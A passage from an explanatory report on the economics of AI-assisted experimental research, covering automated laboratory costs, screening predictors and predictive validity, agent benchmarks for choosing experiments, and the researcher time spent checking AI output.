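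GPT-5's recipes account for only part of the cost reduction. Lysate and DNA made up more than 90% of the cost of the earlier recipe, which was 30% lysate. The new experiments used 25% lysate and about two-fifths less DNA as standard. At the published costs, those smaller amounts explain roughly 40% to 50% of the saving, though the recipes still had to work with less lysate and DNA, and they gave higher yields. Staff also improved the lysate and the DNA design before the fourth round, when GPT-5 gained internet access, data-analysis tools and the paper describing the previous best recipe. Performance jumped in that round, but nobody can say how much each change contributed because they were all introduced together.

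The result is also narrow. Smith and colleagues tried one of the top mixtures on twelve other proteins. Six were plentiful enough to see with a standard laboratory stain, and a more sensitive test detected nine. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) lists the reliance on one protein and one reaction system as a limitation.

Smith and colleagues write that reagents and consumables, not personnel, dominate the cost of experiments in automated laboratories. This may be true of one more plate in a laboratory that is already running, but it seems unlikely for this project as a whole. At 3 cents a reaction, the ingredients for four copies each of 36,000 mixtures come to about $4,300. If 20 people each worked on the project for a month at $100 an hour, their time would cost $320,000. The paper has 52 authors, 46 of them from Ginkgo. The number of authors is a poor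 measure of hours worked, but people wrote all the robot protocols, prepared and loaded the reagents, and tested stock solutions by hand. An estimate for a similar project should include that work as a fixed cost.

### Breakdowns and tasks that resist automation

Only two of the 480 plates in the Ginkgo project's six main rounds had fundamental design flaws. In one, GPT-5's design included more ingredients than the wells were meant to hold. In the other, a unit conversion error left only glucose and ribose in every well. Liquid handling caused more trouble. In early plates, repeated measurements of the same mixture often varied by more than 40% of their average, which made small improvements hard to detect. After staff diluted some stock solutions and changed others to prevent solids from forming, the typical variation fell to 17%.

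Interruptions also add to the cost of automated experiments. Sisson (2026), in *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*, describes the A-Lab in Berkeley, California, where robots mix, bake and scan powders to make new inorganic materials. If a jammed rack, a spill or an empty container of starting material halts the work at night, the system alerts a graduate student, who logs in from bed, checks the cameras and tries to fix the problem. Sisson reports that the laboratory works through experiments at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher, although its team had to correct its best-known paper after outsiders questioned the results. At that speed, an eight-hour stoppage loses as many experiments as one person would complete in 20 working weeks, so paying someone to be on call may be one of the better investments such a laboratory can make.

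Robots handle powders better than many other materials, although sticky ones are still difficult. Coley says that sticky powders, viscous liquids and sensitive intermediate products still demand better robotic dexterity, and that today's best systems are fast and reliable only inside a well-defined search space. *Progress and Prospect of AI in ARPES Workflow* (2026) covers a technique that measures how electrons behave in solids. The technique needs high-quality single crystals or thin films with well-ordered surfaces, and extending autonomous work from powders to such samples remains a challenge. Griffin and colleagues include among the difficult cases experiments with human participants and those that follow a long process, such as the progress of a disease.

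Research on two-dimensional materials, which are sheets a few atoms thick, used to depend almost entirely on handwork. Researchers peel flakes from a crystal, search for good ones under a microscope and stack them. *Qumus* (2026) describes a robotic system designed to do all of this without human intervention. *Autonomous Quantum Transport Measurements of 2D Semiconductors by an AI Agent* (Bauer, Whalen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent in another laboratory that took brief instructions, then planned the measurements, operated instruments at very low temperatures, analysed the data and wrote a report. Its campaigns lasted up to six days. An agent like this saves researchers long shifts, but it occupies the instrument for just as long unless it also needs fewer measurements. If the instrument costs $1,000 a day, a six-day campaign still costs $6,000 in instrument time.

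### Google's trials with real equipment

Google tested whether its Gemini models could reduce the number of attempts an experiment needs. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (Schmidgall, 2026) describes how a large team extended Co-Scientist from proposing hypotheses to taking part in experiments. Part of the work was growing materials by chemical vapour deposition, in which hot gases react and leave a thin solid layer on a surface.

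In one trial, Co-Scientist worked with a semi-automated reactor and chose safe starting chemicals for making MXenes, a family of layered compounds that contain metal and carbon or nitrogen. The run produced a layered material that shares important features with a known MXene. Its atomic structure still needs confirmation, and the price of the experiment should include the cost of that work. Safer starting chemicals might shorten the approval stage.

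In another trial, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of the model that reasons for longer, took minutes to adapt growth recipes to the available equipment. The team then grew single layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulphide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulphide, each in one attempt. The saving depends on how many attempts an experienced grower would have needed. If each attempt costs $500, using the model saved $2,000 per material if a grower usually needs five attempts, but very little if a good grower usually succeeds on the first or second.

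All three semiconductors belong to a well-studied family of compounds. *Qumus* notes that, after two decades, experiments on two-dimensional materials still concentrate on a small set of familiar crystals, including several from this family. A model can draw on many published recipes for them. A first-time success with an unfamiliar compound would be better evidence that AI can reduce the cost of making new materials.

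The team also tested Co-Scientist in biology, using it to predict from a small set of images how engineered bacteria would spread across a surface at different doses of a chemical that switches genes on. The predictions matched unpublished laboratory measurements. If such predictions prove reliable, a laboratory could measure a few doses and use the model to predict the results at others, which would save materials and incubation time.

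### When an automated laboratory pays for itself

An automated laboratory has a high fixed cost and a low marginal cost. If the laboratory costs F to build and run for its useful life, and each experiment costs m by hand and a by robot, the laboratory becomes cheaper than manual work after F / (m − a) experiments.

In a hypothetical laboratory, a technician who costs $100 an hour prepares and measures two samples an hour, using $10 of materials for each, so a manual experiment costs $60. An automated system costs $2 million to buy and install. Maintenance and engineers cost another $400,000 a year for five years, which brings the fixed cost to $4 million. Each robotic experiment costs $15, including materials, which saves $45 over a manual one. The system therefore breaks even after about 89,000 experiments ($4 million ÷ $45). That is nearly 18,000 a year, about what five technicians could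 do.

Researchers can also rent laboratory automation. In a cloud laboratory, such as Ginkgo's, customers submit experiments through software and the provider's robots carry them out. Suppose the provider charges $40 per experiment, and the customer spends $20,000 writing and testing the protocol.

| Experiments over five years | By hand | Rented | Owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | $30,000 | $40,000 | $4.0 million |
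| 10,000 | $600,000 | $420,000 | $4.2 million |
| 100,000 | $6.0 million | $4.0 million | $5.5 million |
| 300,000 | $18.0 million | $12.0 million | $8.5 million |

Renting becomes cheaper than manual work after 1,000 experiments, and owning becomes cheaper than renting only after about 159,000. The Ginkgo project tested mixtures at a rate of 72,000 a year, enough to justify ownership on these assumptions. Few academic projects approach that rate, which helps to explain Mahajan's observation that automation often isn't worthwhile. If an AI agent could write and test the protocol for $2,000 instead of $20,000, renting would become cheaper than manual work after only 100 experiments, so small laboratories could benefit more from cheaper set-up than from cheaper robots.

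The calculation assumes that the robots stay busy and run similar experiments. A laboratory that changes its protocol every month must pay for new programming each time. Failed runs also add to the cost, especially when materials are expensive. If the materials in this example cost $1,000 per experiment instead of $10, a manual experiment would cost $1,050 and a robotic one $1,005. If the robots failed one time in ten and the technician never did, each usable robotic result would cost about $1,117, more than a manual one, and the laboratory would never recover the cost of the system, however many experiments it ran.

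### Delays that money can and cannot remove

The cost of an experiment is a poor guide to how long it takes. An estimator can calculate the shortest possible schedule by counting the rounds that depend on earlier results and multiplying by the time the physical or biological process takes in each. The Ginkgo project had six rounds with a normal incubation of 20 hours, which comes to five days, but it took six months. The laboratory ran about three plates a day, and between rounds the team bought new reagents, improved the lysate and added software. More robots and staff could have removed much of that delay. Limited capacity also left some plates in the incubator for up to 30 hours when the laboratory was busy.

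When a suitable machine was free, the team cut even the 20 hours to six for some plates by shaking them during incubation. An estimator should check whether the biology or the equipment determines a waiting time before treating it as a limit.

Other waits, such as cell growth, are hard to shorten by spending more. A crystal that grows too fast may be useless. Clinical trials combine both kinds of delay. A trial that recruits patients for 18 months and follows each for two years lasts 42 months. Adding more hospitals to the trial could double the recruitment rate and cut the total to 33 months, but even instant recruitment would leave the 24 months of follow-up. Building a large facility adds a delay before any experiment there can start. Griffin and colleagues note that construction of the ITER fusion reactor began in 2013 and that its plasma experiments will not begin until the mid-2030s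 at the earliest.

When the waiting time for an experiment can't be shortened, a project can still finish sooner by using fewer rounds. If a cell experiment takes three weeks and a team needs ten rounds, the waiting alone takes 30 weeks. A model that chooses candidates well enough to reach the same result in four rounds saves 18 weeks. Testing more candidates at once can also replace some rounds, if the laboratory has enough space and the team can choose the candidates without seeing earlier results.

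## Choosing which candidates to test

Computers can propose far more candidates than a laboratory can test, so most projects first score every candidate with a simulation, a trained model or an agent, and then test only those with the best scores. Scoring a candidate costs much less than testing it, so even a poor predictor can save a great deal of money. How much it saves depends on its error rates and on the base rate, which is the share of all candidates that would work.

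### The screening calculation

Suppose a team has 10,000 candidates and 10 of them work, a base rate of 0.1%. A predictor passes 80% of the candidates that work and wrongly passes 1% of the rest. Each laboratory test costs $5,000 and, for simplicity, is always correct.

The predictor passes 8 of the 10 candidates that work and about 100 of the 9,990 that don't. The team runs about 108 tests for $540,000 and finds 8 successes, at about $67,000 each. Without the predictor, testing all 10,000 candidates would cost $50 million, or $5 million per success. The predictor cuts the cost per success by a factor of about 74, even though almost 93% of the candidates it passes are false positives.

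| Case | Tests | Successes | Laboratory bill | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 108 | 8 | $540,000 | $67,000 |
| Predictor passes all 10 that work | 110 | 10 | $550,000 | $55,000 |
| False positives fall from 1% to 0.1% | 18 | 8 | $90,000 | $11,000 |
| Ten times as many candidates, same base rate | 1,079 | 80 | $5.4 million | $67,000 |
| Ten times as many candidates, still only 10 that work | 1,008 | 8 | $5.0 million | $630,000 |

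Cutting false positives helps far more than catching the last two working candidates, because false positives take up 100 of the 108 tests. Starting with ten times as many candidates at the same base rate leaves the cost per success unchanged but multiplies the laboratory bill by ten. That may suit a team that wants 80 successes and can pay for them, but a laboratory that can run only 108 tests a year would need ten years to finish the tests. If none of the extra candidates work, each success costs more than nine times as much as before. An AI system that produces more candidates by lowering its standards moves a project toward this outcome.

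The general formula is

**cost per success = T × [1 + f(1 − b) / (s × b)] + P / (s × b)**

where T is the cost of a test, b the base rate, s the share of working candidates that pass, f the share of the others that pass, and P the cost of one prediction. Here the team needs 1,250 predictions for each success. At 10 cents each they add $125, which hardly matters. At $100 each, a plausible price for a long simulation, they add $125,000, nearly twice the laboratory cost. A team in that position needs an even cheaper filter in front of the simulation.

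### Predictive validity and Eroom's law

A predictor's error rates depend on its predictive validity, which is how well the result of a cheap test matches the outcome that matters. Scannell and Bosley (2016) measure it as a correlation in *When Quality Beats Quantity*. At 1, the test ranks candidates exactly as the final outcome would, and at 0 its ranking is no better than chance. Predictive validity differs from reliability, which is whether a repeated test gives the same answer. Repeating a test helps if it is unreliable, but can't correct for measuring the wrong thing.

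In Scannell and Bosley's model, every candidate has a score on the cheap test and a true score in patients, and both follow a bell curve. A candidate works if its true score exceeds a threshold. The team takes forward only candidates whose score on the cheap test exceeds a cut-off, and it can set a stricter cut-off when it screens more candidates. Over much of the range they examined, raising the correlation between the two scores by 0.1 improved the success rate of later tests more than screening ten times as many candidates did.

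Their equations can be used to estimate the cost of each success. With a base rate of 1% and a correlation of 0.4, a team that screens 1,000 candidates for each one it tests succeeds in about 14% of its tests. At $5,000 a test, each success costs about $35,000. Screening 10,000 candidates per test raises the success rate to 21% and lowers the cost to $24,000. Raising the correlation to 0.5 while still screening 1,000 per test gives a success rate of 23% and a cost of $22,000. If the correlation is only 0.1, screening ten times as many candidates raises the success rate only from 2.3% to 2.6%. Extra screening helps most when the predictor is already good and working candidates are very rare.

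One good test works better than several weak ones combined. Suppose one candidate in ten works and each test passes the top tenth. Finding each true success then takes 14 candidates with a single test that has a correlation of 0.9 with the final outcome, 33 with two tests at 0.7, and 70 with three at 0.6. Adding a test can even lower the success rate if it agrees closely with an earlier test but poorly with the final outcome. Two AI models trained on the same data may well have this problem, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

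Scannell and Bosley developed the model to explain Eroom's law, the long rise in drug development costs mentioned earlier. The inflation-adjusted cost of research per approved drug rose nearly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, even though the tools became far more productive over part of that period. The number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold in the 1980s and 1990s, and the cost of testing a library of compounds against a protein later fell tenfold.

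Their explanation is that drug research stops using its best tests once they have led to good treatments. When a laboratory or animal model predicts well how patients will respond, companies use it to find effective drugs, and there is then less reason to keep researching the disease. Research moves to diseases whose models predict poorly, and those models stay in use because they haven't led to a cure. Scannell and Bosley also suspect that companies relied too heavily on simple molecular tests, whose speed is easier to measure than their validity. A modest fall in average validity could then cancel out a huge gain in speed.

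The calculation shows that falling validity could account for Eroom's law, but not that validity fell. Scannell and Bosley call the explanation a hypothesis and admit that nobody can measure validity precisely, because that would mean giving many candidates to patients, including those that failed the cheap test. They attribute a rise in drug approvals from about 2012 to better models for certain cancers and for rare diseases with simple genetic causes. The rise fits their hypothesis, although other changes could also have caused it.

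This is only a hypothesis, but it is a useful warning about AI. If a laboratory assay has a correlation of 0.4 with results in patients, a model that predicts the assay perfectly also has a correlation of only 0.4 with those results. The model saves the cost of the assay but doesn't change the failure rate in trials. Scannell and Bosley recommend running drugs with known effects through the cheap tests to see which tests would have picked them out. Anyone estimating costs can include this expense as a fixed cost of building the predictor.

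### Prioritised search

A team can also use scores to decide how far down its list to go. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery*, model a team that needs one success and tests candidates in descending order of predicted probability of success. The team stops when a candidate works, or when the next candidate's probability multiplied by the value of a success is less than the cost of the test.

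If a success is worth $1 million and a test costs $5,000, the team should test any candidate with at least a 0.5% chance of success. In the screening case, a candidate that passes the predictor has a 7.4% chance, so it is worth testing. A rejected candidate has about a 0.02% chance and would be worth testing only if a success were worth at least about $25 million.

Better predictions can make this kind of search more likely to succeed and reduce the number of tests it takes. Suppose an old predictor gives each of its best five candidates a 10% chance of success. A team that tests them in order and stops at the first success will succeed 41% of the time and run 4.1 tests on average. If a better predictor finds five candidates with chances of 30%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the team will succeed 55% of the time and run 3.2 tests on average. The last two candidates are weaker than before, but the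 team often stops before it reaches them.

Better prediction can raise or lower the maximum number of tests, because it may reveal more candidates worth testing or rule out many that once seemed worth trying. *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Commercial Innovation* (2019), an earlier draft by Agrawal and colleagues, distinguishes a team that needs one success from a team that wants every worthwhile success. For the second team, better prediction normally means more tests, so a better AI model can increase total laboratory costs while lowering the cost per success. The benefit shrinks if the laboratory can't run the extra tests. The economists therefore treat prediction and testing capacity as complements, meaning that investment in one raises the return on the other.

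A team must also decide whether to test candidates one at a time or together. Testing one at a time lets the team stop at the first success, while testing together is faster. The table compares the two options for the 108 candidates from the screening case, assuming that each test takes a month, the team needs one success and the predictor cannot distinguish among them.

| Method | Average number of tests | Average cost | Average time |
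|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 12 | $61,000 | 12 months |
| Batches of ten | 17 | $86,000 | 1.7 months |
| All at once | 108 | $540,000 | 1 month |

Agrawal and colleagues compare testing candidates one at a time with testing them all at once, and conclude that faster tests favour working one at a time. Halving the length of a test saves six months in the first row of the table and two weeks in the last. They suggest that researchers could get stuck running slow tests side by side even where running fast tests in sequence would be better, because switching requires investment in both prediction and laboratories. Testing in batches makes the choice between the two extremes much less difficult. In the example, batches of ten cost only $25,000 more than single tests and save more than ten months.

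The model assumes that a positive test is always right and that the predictor's probabilities are accurate. If the predictor gives candidates a 10% chance of success when the true figure is 1%, the team will go on testing long after it should have stopped. The team can guard against this simply by comparing predicted and actual success rates after the first few dozen tests.

### Information per dollar

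Some experiments are worth running for what researchers can learn from them, even if the candidate will probably fail. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) gives a rule for an automated laboratory that takes this into account. The laboratory scores each possible experiment by adding the expected usefulness of its result to the information it should provide, then subtracting its cost and risk, with a weight on each of the four parts. It runs the experiment with the highest score.

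Researchers measure information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. A perfect $5,000 test of a candidate with a 7.4% chance of working provides only about 0.38 bits, because the team already expects the candidate to fail. A $500 test that passes 90% of working candidates and 10% of the others provides about 0.16 bits, which is less information in total but more than four times as much per dollar.

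Running the cheap test on all 108 candidates costs $54,000. It passes about 7 that work and 10 that do not, and the full test on those 17 costs another $86,000. The total is $140,000, or roughly $19,000 per success, compared with $67,000 using the full test alone. Most of this saving disappears if the cheap test makes the same mistakes as the predictor.

Many laboratories use Bayesian optimisation when they want to find the best recipe or setting rather than sort candidates into those that work and those that do not. The method has four steps.

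1. Measure a few settings.
2. Fit a statistical model that predicts the result at every other setting and gives a margin of error for each prediction.
3. Choose the next setting by weighing a high predicted result against a large margin of error.
4. Measure it, update the model and repeat.

Suppose the best yield so far is 70%. The model predicts 69% for one untried recipe, give or take 1 point, and 65% for another, give or take 15. The second recipe is probably worse, but it has a much better chance of reaching 80%, so a typical rule would select it for the next test. Late in a project, with money for only one or two more experiments, researchers have less reason to choose an experiment for what they would learn from it.

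### Mixing cheap and costly measurements

Hur and Lee (2026), in *Compressing the Validation Bottleneck*, propose an agent that decides how carefully to measure each sample. They are building an automated laboratory for 3D-printed metals, where a quick hardness test can estimate the result of a slower test of how much pulling force the metal withstands. The agent would accept the estimate when its margin of error is small and run the slower test when the margin is large. Hardness is a good guide within one family of alloys, but the hardness test only dents the surface and cannot detect internal pores that would make the metal snap. The margin of error has to account for this risk, or the agent will skip the slower test on samples that need it. The proposal does not yet have experimental results.

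Bravo-Abad (2026), in *CADAQUES*, reports results from a small simulated problem. CADAQUES is software that counts both the experiments and the decisions about what to try next against a single budget. The task was to find the temperature at which a simple model of a magnet loses its magnetism. The exact value is known, and is about 2.269 in the model's units. Bravo-Abad ran each method ten times, with ten seconds of computing time for each search.

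A fast, noisy simulation took about 40 milliseconds to run, and a more accurate one took about 145. Searches that used only the accurate simulation had time for about 70 measurements, and four out of ten missed the answer by more than 0.3. Other searches spent half their time on fast measurements across the whole range and the rest on accurate ones near the best result. Their typical error was 0.067 and their worst was 0.098. The fast simulation alone did almost as well, with a typical error of 0.068 and a worst error of 0.130. Using the accurate simulation throughout was clearly a poor use of computing time, but ten runs on one problem are too few to show that mixing the two is better than using the fast one alone.

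Bravo-Abad also compared ways of choosing the next measurement, and random choice did best. Its typical error was 0.069, against 0.086 for a basic version of Bayesian optimisation and 0.425 for a local search, which measured near the best result so far. Noise sometimes produced a high reading far from the right temperature, and the other two methods then took much of their data around it. This happened in five of ten runs for the local search and three of ten for Bayesian optimisation. The Bayesian version had no special protection against noise, so the result applies only to simple versions of the method. Random choice also covers the range well when there is one setting and more than a hundred measurements, but it could not do so with twenty settings.

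In the same experiment, Bravo-Abad deliberately kept a time forecast made for a different computer, and the typical measurement took about 7.5 times as long as forecast. A team that records forecast and actual times for every experiment will notice such an error after a few runs, while there is still time to change the plan.

### How well AI agents choose

Language-model agents can choose experiments using published knowledge and the results so far, but their record is mixed. In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap* (2026), an agent based on Claude Opus 5 chose which reaction mixtures from a plate to analyse. It typically reached the best one on about its seventh measurement, and it never named a mixture as best without measuring it. It took longer to choose than a random or fixed rule would because it had to examine each new result first. The test replayed existing data from a single plate,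 so the agent may do better or worse elsewhere.

In *Causal Discovery Bench* (2026), agents had to design experiments to find which variables directly cause an outcome. Across six models, they found the exact answer in 16 of 48 attempts. A fixed statistical procedure found it in 98.7% of its attempts with a smaller budget. Where a standard procedure exists, an agent should probably run it rather than invent its own.

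Agents can also be too quick to trust a good result. *Explore or Confirm?* (2026) gave agents a fixed number of noisy tests to divide between new candidates and repeats. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only 14% of its tests for repeats and often chose a winner it had tested only once. This is risky because the highest reading is usually inflated by luck. If 50 candidates are equally good and each reading has a typical error of 10%, the best reading will overstate the true value by about 22% on average. Retesting the top five once each would add only 10% more tests.

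A more basic failure is to ignore results altogether. Hur and Lee cite a study by Gupta and colleagues in which some agents made the same choices even after the researchers shuffled the experimental results. A buyer can run the same check cheaply on old data before paying for an agent's laboratory experiments.

Stronger models choose candidates better, and their higher price matters little if the experiments are expensive. *Autonomous Science Bench* (2026) tested agents on research campaigns with limited budgets, and 51 of 180 attempts passed. GPT-5.6 Luna passed 28% of the time and cost $1.38 in model use per pass, while GPT-6 Astra passed 72% of the time and cost $14.63 per pass. If each attempt also needed $5,000 of laboratory work, a success would cost about $18,000 with Luna and $7,000 with Astra.

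When the chemistry is cheap, model calls can cost more than materials. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) compared two campaigns to raise the yield of a reaction, one in which people chose the experiments and one in which an agent did. The people ran 50 experiments and the agent ran 23. The agent's materials cost €98 and its model calls cost $110. Its campaign cost €203 in total, 13% less than the people's €233. However, when the people had spent €98 on materials, they had reached a yield of 63.9%, compared with the agent's 58.8%. The agent saved money by running fewer experiments, not by finding better ones. The totals also leave out almost everything except materials and model calls, and one hour of a chemist's time would cost more than the €30 difference.

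Co-Scientist's agents propose, criticise and rank hypotheses, then improve the best. In the search for liver drugs described earlier, two of the three drugs it picked worked in liver cells, while neither of the two Gary Peltz picked did. According to Google DeepMind, the two successful drugs also promoted the growth of new liver cells.

These samples are too small to base a budget on. If two of the five drugs worked, a tool with no skill would still have included both in its three picks 30% of the time. Two successes in three are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%. At $5,000 a test, each success could therefore cost between about $5,000 and $53,000. The liver-cell test also has its own predictive validity, which is how well its results predict what will happen in patients.

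### When errors steer the search

A predictor often makes the same mistake about a whole family of candidates, whereas the screening calculation assumes that false positives are independent. If a simulation overrates molecules with a certain chemical group, they fill the top of the list, and an agent that builds on the highest scores proposes more of them. Running the simulation for longer reduces random noise but doesn't correct this error, so all 108 laboratory tests may go to these overrated molecules.

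Real tests will expose the overrated molecules, but they rarely reveal good candidates that the predictor has rejected. In the screening case, the predictor rejects two molecules that work. Finding one of them by testing rejected candidates at random would take about 3,300 tests on average and cost more than $16 million, so nobody will do it. Checking the predictor's rejections is much cheaper when the test gives a number, such as how tightly a molecule binds. Testing 20 rejected candidates, at a cost of $100,000, can then show whether low scores go with weak binding, even if none of the 20 is good enough to use.

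Missing records make the problem worse. Ding notes that researchers tend to leave failed experiments out of their papers, so models trained on those papers have too few failures to learn from. In one materials study that Ding cites, a model trained on laboratory records that included failures recommended conditions that worked 89% of the time, against 78% for conditions that people chose. At those rates, following the model would take about one-eighth fewer attempts for the same number of successes. Keeping records of failures costs little once the experiments are done.

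Ding recommends choosing the candidate and the method of testing it together, and using independent measurements to correct the predictor during the search. For a protein design, this might mean sending some candidates with middling scores to the laboratory along with the best ones, and measuring their binding directly instead of relying on a second structure predictor. Tests of the middling candidates will find fewer successes than tests of the best ones, but only they are likely to show that the predictor's ranking is wrong.

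A laboratory may eventually do better to abandon a predictor than to keep correcting it. *When Can a Learned Design Surrogate Be Trusted in a Self-Driving Microfluidics* (2026) examines models trained on one set of experiments and then used to guide another. After the first new measurements, a laboratory can keep adapting the old model, stop adapting it, replace it with one fitted only to the new data, or pay for a full recalibration. A simple way to choose is to hold back some of the new measurements and see which model predicts them best. If the old model does worse than one fitted to a dozen new results, its years of earlier data are making the choice of candidates worse.

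## Counting researchers' time and the cost of organising them

An agent that chooses or analyses experiments still needs people to tell it what the project is for, give it the right data and decide whether to believe its answers. Estimates often omit the hours this work takes because nobody bills for them. The simplest way to include them is to list each kind of work, identify what it varies with, such as the number of experiments, and multiply that quantity by the hours needed per unit.

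In a hypothetical three-month project, four researchers give agents 100 tasks, such as cleaning a dataset or fitting a model. For 20 of these tasks, the results have faults that somebody has to repair.

| Work | How to count it | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Supplying context, such as data, laboratory conventions and past failures | Once per project | 30 |
| Specifying tasks | 30 minutes × 100 tasks | 50 |
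| Supervising agents as they work | 15 minutes × 100 tasks | 25 |
| Checking output | 1 hour × 100 tasks | 100 |
| Repairing faulty output | 3 hours × 20 tasks | 60 |
| Coordinating people | 1.5 hours a week × 4 people × 12 weeks | 72 |
| Obtaining money and permission | Once per project | 60 |

The team's time totals 397 hours, or about $40,000 at $100 an hour. Model calls at $5 a task would add $500, so making them free would cut the total cost by only about 1%. Agents that never needed repairs and took half as long to check would save the team 110 hours, or 28%. Coordination, funding and permission would still take 132 hours.

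Meyer, in *AI accelerating scientific discovery*, gives an example from a job developing catheters that measure oxygen in the blood. Designing an experiment took a day, running it took an hour, and analysing and writing up the results took another day. Meyer often spent a further day looking for the boss to discuss them. If an agent had cut the design and the analysis to an hour each, the total would have fallen from 25 working hours to 11, including the eight spent looking for the boss.

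### What scientists say they save

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) combined three sources of data to study how scientists use AI. Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collaborated on the work.

- About 15 million anonymised interactions with Google's Gemini models. Software removed those that had nothing to do with work or that belonged to education, kept the occupations where research is concentrated, and then picked out the scientific work.
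- An inventory of 2,690 specialised AI models, such as those that predict protein structures or the weather, with data on how often other papers cite them.
- A survey of 637 working scientists in the United States and Britain.

The first two sources show that scientists use general models like Gemini for coding, analysis and preparing manuscripts, and specialised models for predictions and data in their own field. In the survey, nearly half of the scientists said they used AI every day. Those who saved time saved just under seven hours a week on average, and mostly spent it on more research.

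Checking AI output uses up some of the time saved. Among the scientists who saved time, almost nine in ten spent more than a tenth of the saving on checking, and 46% spent more than a quarter. These figures imply an average of at least 16%, or 1.1 hours of every seven saved.

It is unclear whether respondents had already subtracted the hours spent checking when they reported saving seven. If they hadn't, the average saving is below six hours. THE Journal's *AI's Productivity Gains in Science Tempered by Time Spent Validating Outputs* (2026) specifies that the average covers only researchers who reported net time savings, so it should not be applied to everyone in a laboratory.

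The sample probably leans towards AI enthusiasts as well. Hall notes in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that recruiting scientists through online panels may have brought in too many frequent AI users. Only 7% of respondents said they rarely or never used AI. The savings are also self-reported, so scientists have to guess how long the work would have taken without AI, which is hard for tasks they no longer do by hand.

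A broader survey suggests that average time savings can mislead even when people report accurately. In *AI and Time at Work*, Lazer, Uslu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 38,375 American adults. Only 9% of workers said AI saved them eight or more hours a week, but they accounted for more than half of all the hours saved. If scientists are similar, one member of a laboratory may save two days a week while most of the others save an hour or two.

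Even at face value, saving seven hours a week is a moderate gain. If work that used to take 45 hours now takes 38, a scientist can do about 18% more of it in the same week.

### Bottlenecks and backlogs

About 44% of the scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years towards later stages, such as physical experiments and data collection. This can happen even as research gets faster. Suppose a project takes ten weeks, six for analysis and four for an experiment. If AI cuts the analysis to two weeks, the experiment becomes the bottleneck, but the project finishes in six weeks. Speeding up the analysis further can then save at most two more weeks.

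The constraint also varies by field. *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science* (Gamble, 2026), an interview with Codreanu, reports that physical experiments or data collection held back nearly a quarter of respondents overall and closer to a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

Another 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. A laboratory that thinks of ten hypotheses a month and tests six will have 48 waiting after a year, enough for eight months of testing. If AI raises the number of new hypotheses to 15 a month, the backlog after a year will be 108, enough for 18 months. The extra hypotheses help only if the six that the laboratory tests each month are better as a result. Codreanu told Gamble that the survey did not examine the quality of the waiting hypotheses.

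Scientists in health and the life sciences reported spending the largest share of their saved time on validation. In these fields, checking a prediction can mean testing it in a laboratory. An estimate that already covers the experiments would count those hours twice if it also included them under validation.

Counting hours also doesn't measure the value of the questions researchers work on. Most respondents said AI had made their field more ambitious, yet nearly half said it encouraged safer projects in their own work. *Using AI gives researchers a career boost* (Brown, 2026) describes an analysis of 42 million papers. Researchers who adopted AI published more and advanced faster, but the range of questions attracting attention may have narrowed. If a scientist spends seven saved hours on a project that matters half as much, the gain is equivalent to three and a half hours.

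### When AI costs more time than it saves

For a single task, the calculation is

**net hours saved = hours the task would take by hand − hours specifying − hours checking − hours repairing**

Writing code by hand to plot a dataset might take a researcher six hours. With an agent, the researcher spends half an hour describing the plots and an hour checking them. One attempt in five needs two hours of repair, which adds 0.4 hours on average, so the agent saves an average of 4.1 hours.

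Using AI can take more time than it saves when checking is slow. Suppose a drug company needs a summary of what animal studies have found about a compound. The summary will contain 40 factual claims, and a specialist could write it in ten hours. Specifying it for an AI system takes one hour. The specialist then spends 12 minutes finding and reading the source of each claim, eight hours in all. Five claims turn out to be wrong and take half an hour each to fix. The total is 11.5 hours, an hour and a half more than the specialist would have needed without AI.

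Interviews reported in *Making Sense of Animal-to-Human Drug Development Evidence* (2026) suggest that the example is realistic. People who do this kind of work described AI output with invented publications, incorrect citations and inaccurate summaries. One said that AI made it much faster to write search queries for a medical database, but that reading the papers still took most of the time. Several found summaries hard to check because the claims were not linked to the passages they were based on.

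Such links could reverse the result. If they cut checking from 12 minutes to four minutes per claim, the summary would take about 6.2 hours and save nearly four hours, even with the same five errors. Buyers comparing AI tools for this work should therefore measure checking time as well as the number of errors.

Usage records give some idea of how often people have to step in. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 academics who use ChatGPT. After about a third of requests, the academics asked for clarification, a check or a revision. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more expertise. These records don't depend on memory, but they miss any checking outside the conversation, and a follow-up may be a new thought instead of a correction. A third is a reasonable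 starting guess for the share of outputs that need a second look, but not for the share that are wrong.

The formula treats everyone's hours as equal, which can hide a loss. Suppose an agent does ten hours of work that a student used to do at $40 an hour, and a professor spends three hours checking it at $150 an hour. The laboratory saves seven hours of labour but spends $50 more on it. Its work also slows down if the professor's time was already the bottleneck.

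### AI bills and salaries

An academic laboratory can compare its AI bill with the cost of a postdoctoral researcher (postdoc), who has a doctorate and works on a temporary contract. According to The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, a laboratory head can employ an experienced postdoc for years at about three-quarters of a staff scientist's salary.

If a postdoc costs $90,000 a year with benefits and works 2,000 hours, each hour costs $45. A subscription at $200 a month costs less than 3% of the postdoc's annual cost. Agents billed by the token can cost far more. Spending $375 on them every working day adds up to $90,000 a year, and each of Anthropic's two cryptography searches cost slightly more than that. At a rough price of $33 to $330 for an hour of ChatGPT Pro thinking, $90,000 buys about 270 to 2,700 hours.

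Time savings alone can't justify a laboratory spending $90,000 on agents for one researcher. Saving seven hours a week over 48 weeks comes to 336 hours, worth about $15,000 at a postdoc's rate and $34,000 at $100 an hour. To justify the expense, the agents would also have to produce results that nobody in the laboratory would otherwise have had the time or skill to produce. The cryptography searches plausibly met that standard, but routine coding help would not.

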